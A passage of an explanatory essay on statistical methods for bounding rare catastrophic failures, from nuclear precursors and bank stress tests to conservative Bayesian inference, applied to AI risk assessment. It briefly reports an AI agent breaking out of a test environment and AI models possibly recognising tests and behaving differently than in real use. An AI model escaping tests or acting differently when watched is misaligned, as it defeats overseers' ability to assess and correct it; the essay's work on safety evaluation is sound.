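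The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then began to collect precursors, events that could have led to core damage if something else had also gone wrong. For each one, analysts estimate the chance that it would have. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Commission put the chance of core damage at about 0.6%, so the event counts as 0.006 of an accident. The estimated accident rate is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of reactor-years:

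$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{\text{reactor-years}}\sum_i P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{precursor}_i)$$

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, found 169 precursors in American reports from 1969 to 1979, a period with only one core-damage accident to count. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 such accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times the 1975 figure.

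The industry thought this estimate was much too high, and later experience gives some support to that view. American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident. At the low end of the 1982 range, they would have had about seven, and the chance of having none would be about 0.1%. Either the estimate was too high, or the extensive changes after Three Mile Island made reactors much safer. We can't tell which from the accident count. We also can't use it to confirm the original claim, since 4,000 reactor-years without such an accident give an upper bound of only about one in 1,300 per reactor-year.

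The number of precursors comes from experience, but the fraction assigned to each comes from a model of the plant. If the model omits a way for a fault to spread, it will undercount the near misses along that path. The count also depends on operators reporting their near misses, which they are less likely to do if each report brings a penalty.

AI developers have precursors too, and METR has investigated at least one incident in detail, but they have nothing like the plant model. When an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, nobody can say with any authority whether the probability of it leading to a catastrophe was 0.006 or one in a million. Collecting incidents is still useful for finding faults and noticing trends, but it can't yet be used to estimate the rate of catastrophes.

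### Pooling records

A thousand reactors running for one year provide a thousand reactor-years of data. Pooling data this way shortens a wait of centuries to decades or less, and banks did the same with their data on operational losses. The method relies on the pooled units having similar risks and failing independently.

Suppose 100 operators run for 30 years without an accident. Those 3,000 operator-years support a claim that the average operator has an accident less than once in 1,000 years. But if 99 operators are perfectly safe and the other has a one-in-30 chance of an accident each year, there is still a 36% chance that the group has no accidents in 30 years. A regulator can therefore learn little from the average about the worst operator, which may be the one it needs to find.

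A record from one setting also may not carry over to another. Engineers reused part of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software in Ariane 5 after it had flown successfully many times. Ariane 5 accelerated sideways faster than Ariane 4, which made a number too large for the space allotted to it, and the rocket broke apart within a minute on its first flight in 1996. The earlier flights were evidence that the software worked only for the range of inputs it met on Ariane 4.

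Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. It notes that researchers also pool data, even across manufacturers, when they study other safety systems such as automatic braking. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's record so far, but it gives weaker evidence about next month's release, for which Waymo relies on separate tests.

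Anthropic's appeal to earlier models is also a kind of pooling. The main objection, which Anthropic lists in its own report, is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A million copies of one model don't provide a million independent trials, because they share every flaw. If a certain message makes one copy misbehave, it will probably make the others misbehave too.

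### Testing the parts

A system that should almost never fail can be built from parts that fail often enough to test. Suppose two programs, written by separate teams, each fail once in 32,000 hours, and the system fails only if both fail in the same hour. If they fail independently, the system fails about once in a billion hours. Testing each program takes only about 95,000 hours without a failure, or about six weeks running 100 copies at once.

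The whole gain from using two programs comes from their failing independently. If one failure in 1,000 affects both, the system fails once in 32 million hours, about thirty times too often. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of a program, all written separately from the same specification. Over a million test cases, several versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, partly because the programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment can confirm independence at the required level. To show that joint failures happen less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run both programs together for three billion hours, which is the test they were trying to avoid.

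Component tests are more useful for finding faults than for calculating a failure rate. The profit and loss attribution test is a component test because it checks how a bank's model values positions separately from how it forecasts markets. Engineers can also choose designs whose reliability does not directly depend on quantities that nobody can determine accurately, as *Design for validation* recommends. On the grid, this could be a mechanical breaker that disconnects an overloaded line whatever the AI does. The operator can trip the breaker thousands of times on a test bench but can't test a regional blackout that way.

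### Creating the rare conditions on purpose

If a failure is likely only in rare conditions, a tester can create those conditions instead of waiting for them. Suppose the grid AI is likely to fail only during an extreme heatwave, which comes once in 50 years. The regulator runs the AI through 300 realistic heatwaves in a test environment, which would take about 15,000 years to observe in the real world, and sees no blackout. By the rule of three, the chance of a blackout in a heatwave is below 1%, so heatwaves cause a blackout less than once in 5,000 years.

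The calculation needs an estimate of how often heatwaves occur, and climate records may give a poor one. It also covers only heatwaves, so it leaves out a cyberattack during a cold spell, and no one can count the conditions that nobody thought of. Bank stress tests have the same limit, because they show what a bank would lose in a chosen scenario but not how likely that scenario is.

A good stress test is based on real events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

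Testing an AI system also requires assuming that it behaves in the test as it would in real use. A bank portfolio does not react to a stress test, but a capable AI may recognise one. Anthropic lists this among the limits of its assessment, because its models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes. If a system can tell tests from real use, three hundred clean tests are evidence about its behaviour in tests and may not show how it behaves elsewhere.

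### Starting from a stated belief

All these methods bring in outside knowledge, and Bayesian methods require the assessor to state it as a number. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which no assessor can honestly supply. Researchers at City University in London developed a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only one or two beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else.

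Suppose the assessor gives a probability θ that a program has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have one, its failure rate *p* could be anything. After *n* trials without a failure, the chance of failure on the next trial is at most:

$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\;\max_p\; p(1-p)^n \;\approx\; \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\frac{1}{e\,n}$$

The worst value of *p* is about 1/*n*, because a program that fails more often would probably have failed already, and one that fails less often is less likely to fail on the next trial. With θ at 90% and 1,000 clean trials, the bound is about one in 24,000. An assessor who started with no opinion would estimate about one in 1,000.

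Nearly all of this large improvement comes from setting θ at 90%. If θ is 50%, the bound rises to one in 2,700. Even with θ at 99%, reaching a bound of one in a billion per hour takes about 420 years of failure-free operation.

With this method, the dispute becomes how to justify the value of θ. A formal proof can support a high value, but in the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues it does so only by assuming that the world model is right. θ can also be estimated from past experience with the same method of checking. If 100 earlier programs passed the same review and ten later turned out to have a dangerous fault, 90% is a fair starting value for θ. This estimate relies on counting again, but it tests the reviewers, whose failures are common enough to count. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are hard to resolve partly because no such record exists for assessments of AI catastrophe.

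### Why a model cannot test itself

Simulation can't make up for a shortage of real data if it uses the model under test. Suppose a bank's daily results are normally distributed, but its model assumes half their true volatility. If the bank simulates a million days from the model, losses exceed VaR on almost exactly 1% of them, whereas real losses exceed it on 12% of days. Simulating more days only brings the result closer to 1%, because every simulated day uses the same wrong volatility.

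The same goes for the world model of the grid. If it omits the effect of hot weather on power lines, no simulated line will ever overload for that reason, however many summers the computer simulates, so the search cannot find that counterexample.

Such simulations can still show whether the code correctly calculates what the model implies, and they can reveal dangerous combinations of events that the model contains but nobody had noticed. They can also show how a test behaves when the model is right, as in Acerbi and Szekely's test of expected shortfall.

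A simulation becomes evidence about the world once someone has checked it against outcomes. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, OpenAI simulated a model's deployment in June 2026 to predict how often the model would misbehave after release, and checked the predictions against what happened. They were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, but they didn't cover behaviour rarer than about once in 200,000 messages. The work used about 1.3 million conversations. If each conversation provides one trial, behaviour at that rate would occur six or seven times, and anything much rarer would leave too few cases to estimate. A service that handles a billion messages a day would still produce behaviour that occurs once in ten million messages about 100 times a day.
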